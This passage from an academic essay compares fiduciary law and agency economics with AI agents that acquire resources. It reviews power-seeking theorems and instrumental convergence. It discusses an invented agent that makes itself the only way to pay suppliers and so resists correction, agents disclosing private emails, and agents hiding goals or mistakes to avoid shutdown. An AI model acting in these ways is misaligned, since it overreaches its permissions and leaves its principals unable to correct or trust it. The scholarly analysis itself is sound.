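Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges normally leave business decisions alone, presuming that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. But directors who have a personal stake in both sides of a deal usually have to prove that it was entirely fair. In *Unocal* the court adopted an intermediate test for takeover defences, because directors who resist a bid may be acting mainly for themselves. They must show that they had reasonable grounds to believe the bid threatened the company and that their response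 was reasonable in relation to the threat. Approval by a majority of independent directors strengthens their case.

So the court treated the prospect of keeping control as a reason for suspicion in itself, although nobody was taking the company's property. It applied a less strict test than the fairness test that would normally apply if a director bought company land for himself. It held that the directors had "both the power and duty" to oppose a bid they considered harmful, without requiring an express grant of that power, and it reviewed how they had used it.

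The effect of this closer review is open to dispute. Mitchell (2023) argues that Delaware's takeover decisions of the 1980s only appeared to end the courts' deference to directors. Unocal's own directors passed the test, and if a firm relied on a similar test to restrain an AI agent, most of the agent's acquisitions might pass too.

### Managers who enlarge what they do not own

Economists have their own explanations of why people value control over assets that belong to someone else. Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) examines firms with substantial free cash flow, which is the money left after a firm has funded every project likely to earn more than its cost of capital (roughly the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk). Shareholders would be better off if managers paid this money out. But a payout leaves managers with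 fewer resources under their control, and they may have to ask investors for money later. Expanding the firm increases managers' power, and often their pay, because executive pay tends to rise with sales.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which had plenty of cash after the price rises of the 1970s. Many companies kept spending heavily on exploration when returns were poor, and some bought businesses unrelated to oil. He thought debt could help, because lenders can enforce interest payments, whereas shareholders can't force managers to keep paying dividends.

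Unocal's directors defended their positions without trying to build a larger company, which makes it hard to treat all control as the same thing. When they considered a plan similar to the defence they adopted, they learned that it would add between $6.1 billion and $6.5 billion of debt and that its main effect would be less exploratory drilling. The plan would have left them in charge of a company with less money to spend.

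Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, explained how managers can protect their positions by choosing ordinary investments that are worth more under them than under anyone who might replace them. Suppose a chief executive who knows Brazil well can choose between two investments. A chain of Brazilian shops would be worth $100 million with her in charge but only $70 million under the best available successor. A warehouse business would be worth $110 million whoever ran it. Shareholders would prefer the warehouses. But if she opens the shops, replacing her will cost the firm $30 million, and she can use that to demand higher pay or more freedom. The firm owns the shops, and her only gain is that she has become expensive to dismiss.

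The AI agent in the invented case becomes expensive to replace in much the same way, though it may have nothing to bargain for.

William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) applied similar ideas to public officials, who can't own their departments or pocket the surplus. Niskanen argued that officials try to maximise their budgets because most of what they care about, including salary, reputation, power and the ability to hand out jobs, tends to grow with the budget. They often succeed because the politicians who fund them know less than they do about what the work costs.

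Suppose a town values 20 miles of resurfaced road at $1.6 million, and the roads department can do the work for $1.2 million. Forty miles would cost $2.4 million and be worth only $2.4 million, because the crews repair the worst roads first and later miles add less value. The town does best with 20 miles, which gives it a net gain of $400,000. But if the department offers 40 miles or nothing, and the council doesn't know that a smaller job is possible, the council has no reason to refuse, and the department does twice as much work as it should. In the simplest version of Niskanen's model, where the value of each extra mile falls at a steady rate and the budget just covers the cost, officials always produce twice the best amount.

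Later research supports parts of this theory better than others. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, 1989) found little connection between the growth of US federal agencies and their employees' salaries, which weakens one of the main reasons for officials to want growth. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, 1991) found more support for the claim that officials ask for larger budgets than for the claim that they personally profit from them.

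Patrick Dunleavy's *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) argued instead that senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small unit close to ministers than manage a huge department. That would explain why senior British officials accepted reforms in the late 1980s that moved much of the government's routine work into separate agencies. In 1991 Niskanen himself came to think that officials try to maximise their discretionary budget and care less about the size of their department. The discretionary budget is the money they can direct as they like after covering the minimum cost of the work their sponsors expect.

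### Control as a private gain

These theories differ on what people who manage other people's assets want, but in all of them control can benefit someone who doesn't own the assets. The Delaware judges assumed the same when they decided to examine takeover defences more closely. Unocal's directors, for example, controlled assets that belonged to the company. So the fact that everything an AI agent gathers belongs to its principal isn't enough to rule out that the agent benefits itself.

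But the law's response to this kind of gain gives little support to the argument's last step, that agents lack authority to acquire resources unless the principal has specifically granted it. A fiduciary who wants to keep a profit needs informed consent, and under the Restatement that consent must concern a specific act or type of act, which is fairly close to an express grant. Directors who want to strengthen their control of a company, however, don't generally need shareholders to authorise each step beforehand. They have broad powers, which they must use for proper purposes, and a court may later ask them to justify what they did. On this model, the firm in the invented case would ask its AI agent why it needed administrator rights over the payments, and whether more limited access would have been enough.

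Comparing AI agents with managers is also open to a serious objection, because managers mostly value control for what it brings them. In Jensen's theory, executives expect higher pay. Shleifer and Vishny's manager wants to be harder to dismiss, and many of Niskanen's officials enjoy running something large. For someone with no interest in money, status or job security, a bigger department might just mean more work. An AI agent may have no interest in any of these, and the economic theories don't show that such an agent would gain from having control.

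Niskanen anticipated part of this objection. He thought that even an official who cared little about money and mainly wanted to improve public services would usually seek a larger budget, because improvements cost money. An AI agent with a task is more like that official than like a greedy executive. But it sounds odd to say that the official enriches herself by getting more money for vaccinations, even if she asks for far too much. She gains leverage, and whether this is a gain *for her* depends on whether success in her work counts as her own interest.

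Delaware courts have also restrained directors who sought control for unselfish reasons. In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corp.* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1988), a shareholder wanted to enlarge Atlas's board from seven members to fifteen and fill the eight new seats with its own candidates. The directors quickly added two members of their own, which left only six seats and put a majority out of reach. The judge accepted that they had acted in good faith, believing the shareholder's plans would harm the company. He still set the appointments aside, because the directors had acted to stop shareholders from electing a new majority and had no compelling justification. According to Thompson's *The New Unocal*, Delaware's courts have since absorbed the *Blasius* standard into the *Unocal* test.

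*Blasius* suggests that a principal can object to an agent's leverage even when the agent has no selfish use for it. But the judge was protecting the shareholders' right to choose who ran their company, and his reasoning would have been the same if the directors had wanted to retire. A firm could object on similar grounds to an AI agent that made itself impossible to replace.

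## What does an AI agent gain when it acquires resources?

Researchers who expect AI agents to accumulate resources reason that money, computing power and access will probably help an agent achieve whatever it is trying to do. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire them, even if it doesn't want pay or job security the way a manager does. The second step of the argument, that an AI agent benefits itself when it acquires resources beyond what its task requires, depends on this reasoning.

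### The informal argument

As Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Omohundro (*The Basic AI Drives*, 2008) and Bostrom (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012) both expected an advanced AI agent to want to survive, acquire resources, keep its current goals and improve its own abilities.

An agent can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, in an example that Tarsney borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An agent whose goal is to make more paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if the goal changed. Resources help with most projects. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would still often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

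Bostrom adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that a system's intelligence places no limits on its final goals. A brilliant system could have the final goal of curing diseases or of counting blades of grass. If this is right, people can't predict an AI agent's final goals from its capability alone, but they may still be able to predict some of the means it will use.

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that resources would be useful to many agents with the claim that those agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad uses the example of a bank robbery to separate the two claims, and Gallow draws the same distinction.

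The second step of the argument depends mainly on the claim about usefulness, because that step is about what an AI agent gains once it has acquired something. How often AI agents try to acquire things affects how much a rule about acquisition would matter in practice.

### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the informal argument into mathematics. They imagine an agent that moves between a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building or the stages of a project. A reward function gives each state a number for how much an agent with a particular goal values being there. A discount rate, γ (gamma), represents how much the agent cares about the future. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as the same reward now.

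They define the power of an agent in state s as follows:

> POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest total reward an agent could expect to collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front turns the total into roughly an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore roughly how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals.

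Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever. The average reward there is 1/2, so the discounted total is 5 on average. Subtracting 1/2 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 1/9 gives a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can instead settle in whichever of two states it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, because the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average.

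More generally, if an agent can pick the best of n outcomes, and their values to it are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it can expect a value of n/(n + 1). (The chance that all n values fall below x is xⁿ, so the highest value averages 1 − 1/(n + 1).) For example, an AI agent with only enough computing power to run one particular marketing campaign can expect a value of 1/2. If it acquires enough computing power to choose among three campaigns, it can expect 3/4.

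Further acquisitions are worth less and less. A fourth campaign to choose from would add only 1/20. If each extra option also came with a loss of 0.06 on the same scale, the agent would stop at three, so an agent can value resources without wanting to acquire them endlessly.

Of the three senses of self-benefit, POWER is closest to leverage. The formula doesn't consider who owns the resources, and "reward" is a number that ranks states, which needn't feel good to anyone. But POWER is an average over goals the agent might have had, while leverage depends on the agent's actual goal. A warehouse can raise an AI agent's POWER because it would help with many goals, but it gives no leverage to an agent whose only job is to translate a letter.

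Turner and colleagues acknowledge another way their formula differs from ordinary ideas of power. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the formula, based on the best strategy the agent knows about. By this measure, a password gives little power to an AI agent that can't work out what it opens.

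### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues' main results are about agents that follow an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible reward. They prove that if one state gives an agent all the options of another, apart from a relabelling, the first state gives at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Under some further conditions, most reward functions also make it optimal to move towards the larger set of options.

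"Most" here refers to a count of the ways an agent could value its possible outcomes. Suppose an AI agent can shut down, finish project A or finish project B, and it values one of these endings at 5, another at 3 and the third at 1. There are six ways to assign these values, and shutting down gets the 5 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does best by continuing to run. Turner and colleagues show that a similar count holds in many environments, because shutting down is typically a single state that leads nowhere else. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player at one point dies by going left but can reach thousands of different long-run outcomes by going other ways. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

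But optimal agents don't always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two routes, one giving the agent a POWER of 3/4 and the other 2/3. If rewards are random, the more powerful route has only a one in three chance of being the better choice. For most reward functions it is a detour that delays an agent that already knows it wants something on the direct route.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in and chooses perfectly. Turner and colleagues point out that few real tasks or trained systems meet these conditions, although they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents will stockpile resources at other people's expense. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when one agent's power-seeking tends to disempower others.

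Thorstad has two objections to the counting method itself. In one, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland contains so many states that, by the same count, most agents should want to go there. If that were true, engineers could make AI agents safe by offering them Dreamland. Thorstad thinks it more plausible that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not much help in predicting what an agent will do.

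This also limits the marketing example. Three campaigns are worth 3/4 to the AI agent only if they differ in ways it cares about. If they are the same advertisement in three shades of blue, the agent has gained almost nothing.

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if someone swapped them. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. His upbringing strongly influenced his values, and training similarly makes some goals much more likely than others in an AI agent. This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an agent gains from having more options, which can be true even of an agent with carefully chosen values.

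### Would AI agents pursue resources?

Gallow tests the informal argument by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asking what she would rationally choose. In any one-off choice between two actions, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. So if she can either acquire a resource or leave it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

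This result seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' theorem because the two models differ in what an agent can care about. Gallow lets Sia have desires about how she reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. If she wants to calculate pi, she may prefer to spend her time calculating rather than collecting more computers. In the marketing example, the AI agent cares only about which campaign it runs. If it also disliked negotiating for computing power, having more campaigns to choose from might not be worth the negotiation.

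Gallow finds that when Sia faces a series of decisions, she tends to favour actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be her favourite. She is also somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

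Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even surviving. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. A preference for more choices could lead her to play.

Random desires are a poor model of a commercial AI agent, though, because somebody has given it a task, and the value of extra resources depends on that task. In Gallow's example, if Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. But the instruction "grow online sales" has no deadline and no point at which the job is finished, so more money would nearly always help. An AI agent given that instruction has a reason to acquire resources that doesn't depend on any theorem about random goals.

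Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. In his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and something more. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Under a stricter definition, the more powerful position extends what the agent can achieve in every direction. An agent with any real preferences will almost certainly choose that position, and will even take some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might come close to extending an agent's options in this way, although he admits that this view of them is highly idealised.

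Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no single ranking by power can always predict how agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof for three possible outcomes compares two actions. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one prefers the first action, which makes its chance of a good outcome 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which makes its chance of getting that outcome 3/5 instead of 1/2. No single ranking of the two actions by power predicts both choices.

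Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that chance attractive unless they were already doing very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world with many competing powers, like ours, seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want, so the thesis may predict relatively little.

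An AI agent with a narrow goal might gain nearly as much from controlling a small domain as from absolute power. For example, an agent with a $50,000 marketing budget has no prospect of controlling the world, but if it cares only about one firm's sales, control over that firm's money, website and suppliers might be nearly as useful to it. This goes beyond Tarsney's own claim.

Thorstad is the most sceptical of the three. He argues that fears of an AI catastrophe depend on a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He concludes that neither a leading informal argument nor Turner and colleagues' theorem establishes this claim. The informal argument starts from the fact that developers can't specify goals perfectly. Thorstad accepts that AI agents' goals will sometimes be slightly wrong, but he sees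 little evidence that they will be wrong enough for the agents to accept disempowering humanity to achieve them. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds.

A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an AI agent will do when it holds real passwords. Still, Thorstad is right that the claim about catastrophe needs much more support than the modest claim, and the comparison with fiduciaries requires only the modest one.

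In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that anyone who uses even a modest version of Bostrom's argument has to explain what it means for something to promote a goal. He disputes that existing accounts of promotion can support the argument's alarming conclusions. On one such account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. An AI agent can then gain from a resource it never uses, provided that having it in reserve improves the odds of success.

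### The principal's share of the gain

Now suppose the AI agent in the marketing example works for a firm that has its own view of how good each campaign would be. The agent still picks the campaign that is best by its own standard. How much the firm can expect to gain from that choice depends on how its values relate to the agent's.

| The firm's values | One campaign available | Best of three, chosen by the agent | Best of nine, chosen by the agent |
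|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the agent's | 1/2 | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| Unrelated to the agent's | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opposed to the agent's | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/10 |

In the bottom row, a campaign worth 0.8 to the agent is worth 0.2 to the firm, so the agent's best choice is the worst one for the firm. In every row, being able to choose among three campaigns raises the agent's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4. The same acquisition can therefore benefit both, benefit only the agent, or harm the firm, depending on how closely their preferences agree.

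Most real cases would fall between the rows. Suppose the firm's valuation of a campaign is a weighted average of the agent's valuation and an unrelated random number, where the weight on the agent's valuation, w, reflects how well the agent understands what the firm wants. With three campaigns, the firm's expected value is 1/2 + w/4. If the extra computing costs the firm 0.1 on the same scale, it is worth buying only when w is more than 0.4.

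These numbers support a serious objection to the second step of the argument. An AI agent gains leverage only relative to a goal. If its goal is the firm's goal, the extra computing benefits the firm, and it is misleading to add that the agent benefits *itself*. The same doubt arose about Niskanen's official who wants more money for vaccinations. Gallow makes a similar point about how power is defined. If power just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without cost, it is of course useful, but what counts as power differs from agent to agent. He sees no reason to assume that more power for Sia, in this sense, would mean less for humanity.

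Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. They also all want mushrooms and green peppers, so it doesn't matter who orders. But Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer to each other, because one person can be sure of getting his way only if the others can't stop him.

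The objection would succeed completely in an assistance game, a model from computer science in which a human and an AI agent receive the same payoff, which depends only on the human's goal. The agent doesn't know the goal at the start, so it has to learn it by watching the human or asking questions. It can't gain anything for itself alone, because its payoff is the human's payoff.

Uncertainty about what the firm wants also gives the AI agent less reason to acquire resources. If it knows nothing about which of three campaigns the firm prefers, it can only choose at random, and a random choice is worth 1/2 on average, the same as having only one campaign. The extra computing becomes valuable only after the agent has asked the firm what it prefers. The agent also has some reason to let the firm switch it off, because a firm that tries to do so has probably seen something that the agent misunderstood.

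But a firm can still have reason to object to an AI agent's leverage even if the agent shares its goal. People make mistakes about how to get what they want. If the firm keeps choosing bad campaigns, the agent could serve the shared goal better by ignoring the firm's instructions, and would then have a use for the ability to do so. Even if the firm shared in everything the agent gained, it could object that the agent had taken away its choice, just as the good faith of Atlas's directors did not save their appointments.

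### Why nobody can check the match in advance

The objection also assumes that the AI agent shares the firm's goal. Tarsney isn't sure how difficult alignment (giving AI agents the goals people intend them to have) will be, so he argues only that people shouldn't be extremely confident that an agent shares the firm's goal before it has had a chance to pursue its goals in the real world.

Thorstad describes an experiment that shows why a test can mislead. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also came to value collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An observer would have had trouble telling which goal an agent had while keys were scarce, because collecting keys and opening chests both require picking up keys. Acquiring computing power could be similarly ambiguous, since an AI agent might do it to increase sales or to increase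 some measure that usually rises with sales.

Inspecting the system directly may not settle the question, because advanced AI systems are complex and still difficult to interpret. Thorstad adds that a system with the wrong goals might have a reason to hide them. The AI agent may be no more able to check than the firm is. Even in an assistance game, an agent that starts with a mistaken idea of what its principal could want may never consider what the principal actually wants, and it could then loyally pursue the wrong goal.

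Human agents present the same difficulty, as Lord Wright recognised in *Regal*. A principal who can't tell a shared gain from a private one may reasonably be suspicious of both.

However, uncertainty alone doesn't justify refusing every acquisition. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 90% chance that its AI agent shares its values and a 10% chance that the agent has the opposite values. If the agent can choose among three campaigns, the firm expects a value of 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.70, compared with 0.50 from a single campaign. If the computing is cheap, the firm should want the agent to have it.

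If the firm can notice a bad match and go back to the single campaign, which is worth 1/2, its expected payoff rises slightly, to 0.725. If the chance of a good match is only 60%, the firm expects 0.65 if it can reverse the decision and 0.55 if it can't. The ability to reverse the decision is worth four times as much as before because the firm is four times as likely to need it.

In the invented case, the firm could presumably cancel or resell at least part of the $20,000 computing reservation if the AI agent turned out to have the wrong goals. The firm would find it much harder to end the agent's position as the only way to pay suppliers, because it would need the agent's cooperation or have to miss payments for a while. Both acquisitions might help the agent increase sales. But if its goal doesn't match the firm's, the payment arrangement also protects the agent from correction, which is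 a gain the firm would not share.

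## Can an AI agent have an interest that conflicts with its principal's?

If an AI agent makes itself hard to correct and its firm gains nothing from this, the agent and the firm seem to have a conflict of interest. But for decades, legal writers thought that software had no interests that could conflict with anyone's. Some recent authors still think so, even though they consider AI agents unreliable.

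### The case against self-interest

Kolt collects older denials that software can have interests of its own. Anthony Bellia, who wrote in 2001 about contracts made by software, thought that a bot was "not a utility maximizer" and exercised no judgement. Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's lead author, compared such programs in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Radin, who said that computers don't embezzle, added that a computer would not "embark on a frolic of its own", using the legal term for an employee's detour on private business. All three were thinking of programs that carried out fixed instructions, which gave their owners no reason to worry about conflicting interests.

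In a later version of the denial, software can have aims. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey wrote in 2019 that robots needn't care about money and "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Matthew Oliver thought that programmers could make an AI program care about its own resources, but that doing so would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Both remarks are compatible with an AI agent having a different aim from its principal's, since a program that developers reward for the wrong thing may pursue it without any greed.

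Part of Kolt's reply is that there is only limited evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest. He also points out that they can fail their users without pursuing it, for example by using someone's confidential information to create marketing material or train a new model. And he thinks the problem is often competence rather than motivation, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policies because it has never encountered a similar question.

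Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that US agency law was designed for humans, who tend to protect themselves and so can be deterred from disloyalty by the risk of losing their income, reputation or freedom. AI agents have none of these to lose, but Cheong and colleagues find that they behave disloyally anyway. In one case they cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than the owner described a request as urgent. Someone might have had to bribe a human employee to get the same emails, but the AI agents had no reliable way to verify who was entitled to give them instructions.

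*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier, anonymous version of much of this argument, gives an example in which self-interest is useful, so an agent with nothing to lose is not automatically safer. A homeowner tells an estate agent to hide a crack in the house from buyers. A human agent refuses because she could lose her licence, while an AI agent without safety guardrails drafts a misleading form.

This argument is persuasive if an interest means something like a salary or a career. But the word has wider meanings, and an AI agent could have interests under one of these but not under another.

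### Interests as welfare

In one sense, something has interests if events can be good or bad for it. A dog has an interest in being fed, whereas a car has no interest in being serviced, although its owner does.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter, so an AI system would need feelings to have any welfare. According to desire theories, a being is better off when it gets what it wants. According to objective-list theories, goods such as knowledge and friendship make a life better whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. Many philosophers also think that nothing can be good or bad for a being that isn't conscious.

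In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems of the time for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have a kind of agency that matters morally. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that, on several leading theories, some existing AI agents built on language models already have welfare, perhaps even without consciousness.

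The comparison with fiduciaries doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose an AI agent that processes a firm's invoices can suffer, and the work makes it miserable but its misery doesn't affect how it does the work. It has an interest in the welfare sense, and people may owe it better treatment, but the firm can still rely on its work. Or suppose a desire theory of welfare is correct and the agent's only desire is for the firm's sales to rise. Then it is better off whenever sales rise, which is what the firm asked for. Welfare creates a conflict of interest only if it leads the agent to make decisions that depart from what the firm wants, and an agent without welfare might make such decisions too.

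### What an agent keeps because it knows more

Economists who study agents look at agency rents. An agency rent is what an agent gains, beyond the least it would have accepted for the job, because it knows something the principal doesn't.

Suppose a roof repair is worth $2,000 to Ana. The job will cost the roofer either $600 or $900, with equal probability, and only he knows which. If Ana offers $900, he will always accept, and she gains $1,100. If she offers $600, he will accept half the time, and she gains $700 on average. She therefore offers $900, and the roofer keeps $300 whenever the job costs him $600, so his rent from knowing the cost averages $150.

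There is a limit to what the roofer can gain this way. If the repair were worth only $1,100 to Ana, she would do better to offer $600 and risk getting no repair, since her average gain would be $250 instead of $200. The roofer would then earn no rent. However much he knows about roofs, Ana can refuse to pay more than the repair is worth to her.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed how large such rents could become. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano described a future in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, and gradually lose control of where society is heading. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this amounted to predicting enormous agency rents. He knew of no economic research suggesting that rents become enormous when agents are much smarter than their principals.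 Christiano disputed Hanson's reading of the scenario.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the disagreement in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020). They concluded that Christiano's scenario doesn't require massive rents, because its biggest losses occur outside the relationship between a principal and an agent. They also urged caution in applying the economists' models to AI, because the models rarely include a principal who is much less capable than the agent, and they usually assume that contracts are enforceable and that agents work for pay.

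The assumption about pay is the hardest to apply to an AI agent. An AI agent receives no fee, so its rent would have to consist of resources it can use as it likes, like the discretionary budget that Niskanen thought officials wanted. An AI agent could easily end up with such a budget. Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that the same model can use up to 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for) on one attempt at a coding task as on another. A firm that wants the task finished might therefore allow $30 for work that sometimes costs $1.

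But the models in that research also underestimated their own consumption, so an AI agent may initially know no more than the firm about what the task will cost, though it learns more as it works. If the task costs $1, the remaining $29 becomes a rent only if the agent spends it on something the firm doesn't want. An agent with no other aim would leave the money alone, or perhaps check its work again. The possible rent is the amount an agent could spend on a separate aim, and it isn't evidence that the agent has one.

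### Interests as influences on judgement

The philosopher Michael Davis, who has written about conflicts of interest since 1982, uses "interest" more broadly. In his account, someone has a conflict of interest if they have to exercise judgement on another person's behalf and have an interest that tends to interfere with it. The interest can be any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that makes their judgement less reliable than normal without making them incompetent. Money and family are the most common examples, but gratitude would also count.

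Davis compares a conflict of interest to dirt in a sensitive gauge. The dirt gains nothing, but it is a problem because people rely on the gauge and may not know how inaccurate it has become.

An AI agent can have an interest that conflicts with its principal's if its training has given it a slightly wrong goal. For example, a firm may want lasting sales, but its AI agent may have learned to favour all recorded sales, including those of goods that customers later return.

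| Campaign | Recorded sales | Share returned | Sales the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 30% | $70,000 |
| B | $80,000 | 5% | $76,000 |

The agent chooses campaign A, which costs the firm $6,000 in lost sales. A marketing manager whose bonus depended on recorded sales would be tempted to make the same choice, and most people would say she had a conflict of interest. The AI agent gets no bonus and need not feel anything, but its judgement is unreliable in the same way. So an AI agent can have an interest in Davis's sense without having any welfare.

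Davis's exclusion of incompetence helps keep this definition from turning every software fault into a conflict of interest. An AI agent that was bad at arithmetic would also misjudge campaigns, but it would sometimes favour A and sometimes B, and better arithmetic would solve the problem. The agent that favours recorded sales goes wrong only when recorded and lasting sales differ, and always in the same direction. Greater skill could make this error worse, because the agent would find more customers who buy things and return them.

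Some cases fall between the two. The AI agents that disclosed the 124 emails gave way to a stranger's pressure, which is an outside influence, but they also couldn't verify who was in charge, which looks more like incompetence. Cheong and colleagues cite a case closer to what Davis had in mind, in which another AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before granting someone else's request, but granted it without doing so.

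A sceptic could also object that an interest has to belong to somebody, and that Davis's definition, which he wrote for people and organisations, doesn't apply to software. This is a fair point about ordinary English. But a human agent can have a conflict without expecting any gain, as Ben might if a friend wanted to buy Ana's car. Ana would worry because she couldn't rely on his advice, and the firm has the same reason to worry about its AI agent.

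This answer weakens the argument that AI agents benefit themselves. If an agent can have a conflict of interest without gaining anything, an AI agent's conflict doesn't show that it has gained. But the answer also suggests that the reasons for the rule against conflicts might apply to AI agents even if the reasons for the rule against profits do not.

### A substitute for human nature

Lord Herschell's remark about human nature, which English judges still quote to justify both rules, comes from the libel case *Bray v Ford* (House of Lords, 1896). Ford was vice-chairman of the governing body of Yorkshire College in Leeds and was also paid to act as the college's solicitor. Bray, another governor, circulated a letter accusing Ford of improperly profiting from his position, and Ford sued. The House of Lords ordered a new trial because the judge had misdirected the jury.

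Herschell didn't think the rule rested on morality, so he could accept that a trust might sometimes be better off paying its own trustee for professional work than hiring a stranger. His case for the rule therefore depends on how likely people are to give in to temptation, and on whether preventing this is worth losing some good arrangements.

For AI agents, an argument from "human nature being what it is" would have to rest on something like how they are trained. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, so the resulting system may pursue something slightly different from what they intended. Neither they nor its users can be sure from inspecting the system whether it does.

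This substitute has much less evidence behind it. Courts have dealt with human dishonesty for centuries and know what tends to tempt people. A trustee who can buy trust land cheaply has an obvious temptation, and the law can treat such a sale as suspicious in advance. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. The theory of instrumental goals suggests that an AI agent might seek resources and protection from correction, but this is a prediction rather than a record of how AI agents behave.

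Developers can also retrain a model, whereas Herschell could not change human nature. If tests show that an AI agent favours recorded sales, its developer may be able to correct the fault, and a permanent rule would then prevent useful acts for no good reason. This is an argument for rules that firms can relax as they learn more about a particular system.

On the other hand, copies of a model share its faults. Kolt quotes Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, who observe that people can duplicate a trained AI system any number of times and that a single platform can interact with billions of people. If one solicitor in a hundred is dishonest, most clients are safe, but a harmful tendency in a popular AI agent puts every user at risk in the circumstances that trigger it. Those users may all discover the problem at about the same time.

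### Which fiduciary rules still work?

Many fiduciary rules work by threatening penalties. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, who wrote that "the functional core of fiduciary obligation is deterrence". The award in *Rukhadze* may deter other businesspeople, but neither liability nor an order to hand over profits can deter an AI agent that has nothing to lose.

A firm could try to replace lawsuits with the threat of switching the agent off. An agent with a goal might respond, but the threat would also give it a reason to hide its mistakes and make itself harder to switch off. If developers trained an agent to care about its own survival so that the threat would work, they would create the kind of self-interest that Oliver warned about.

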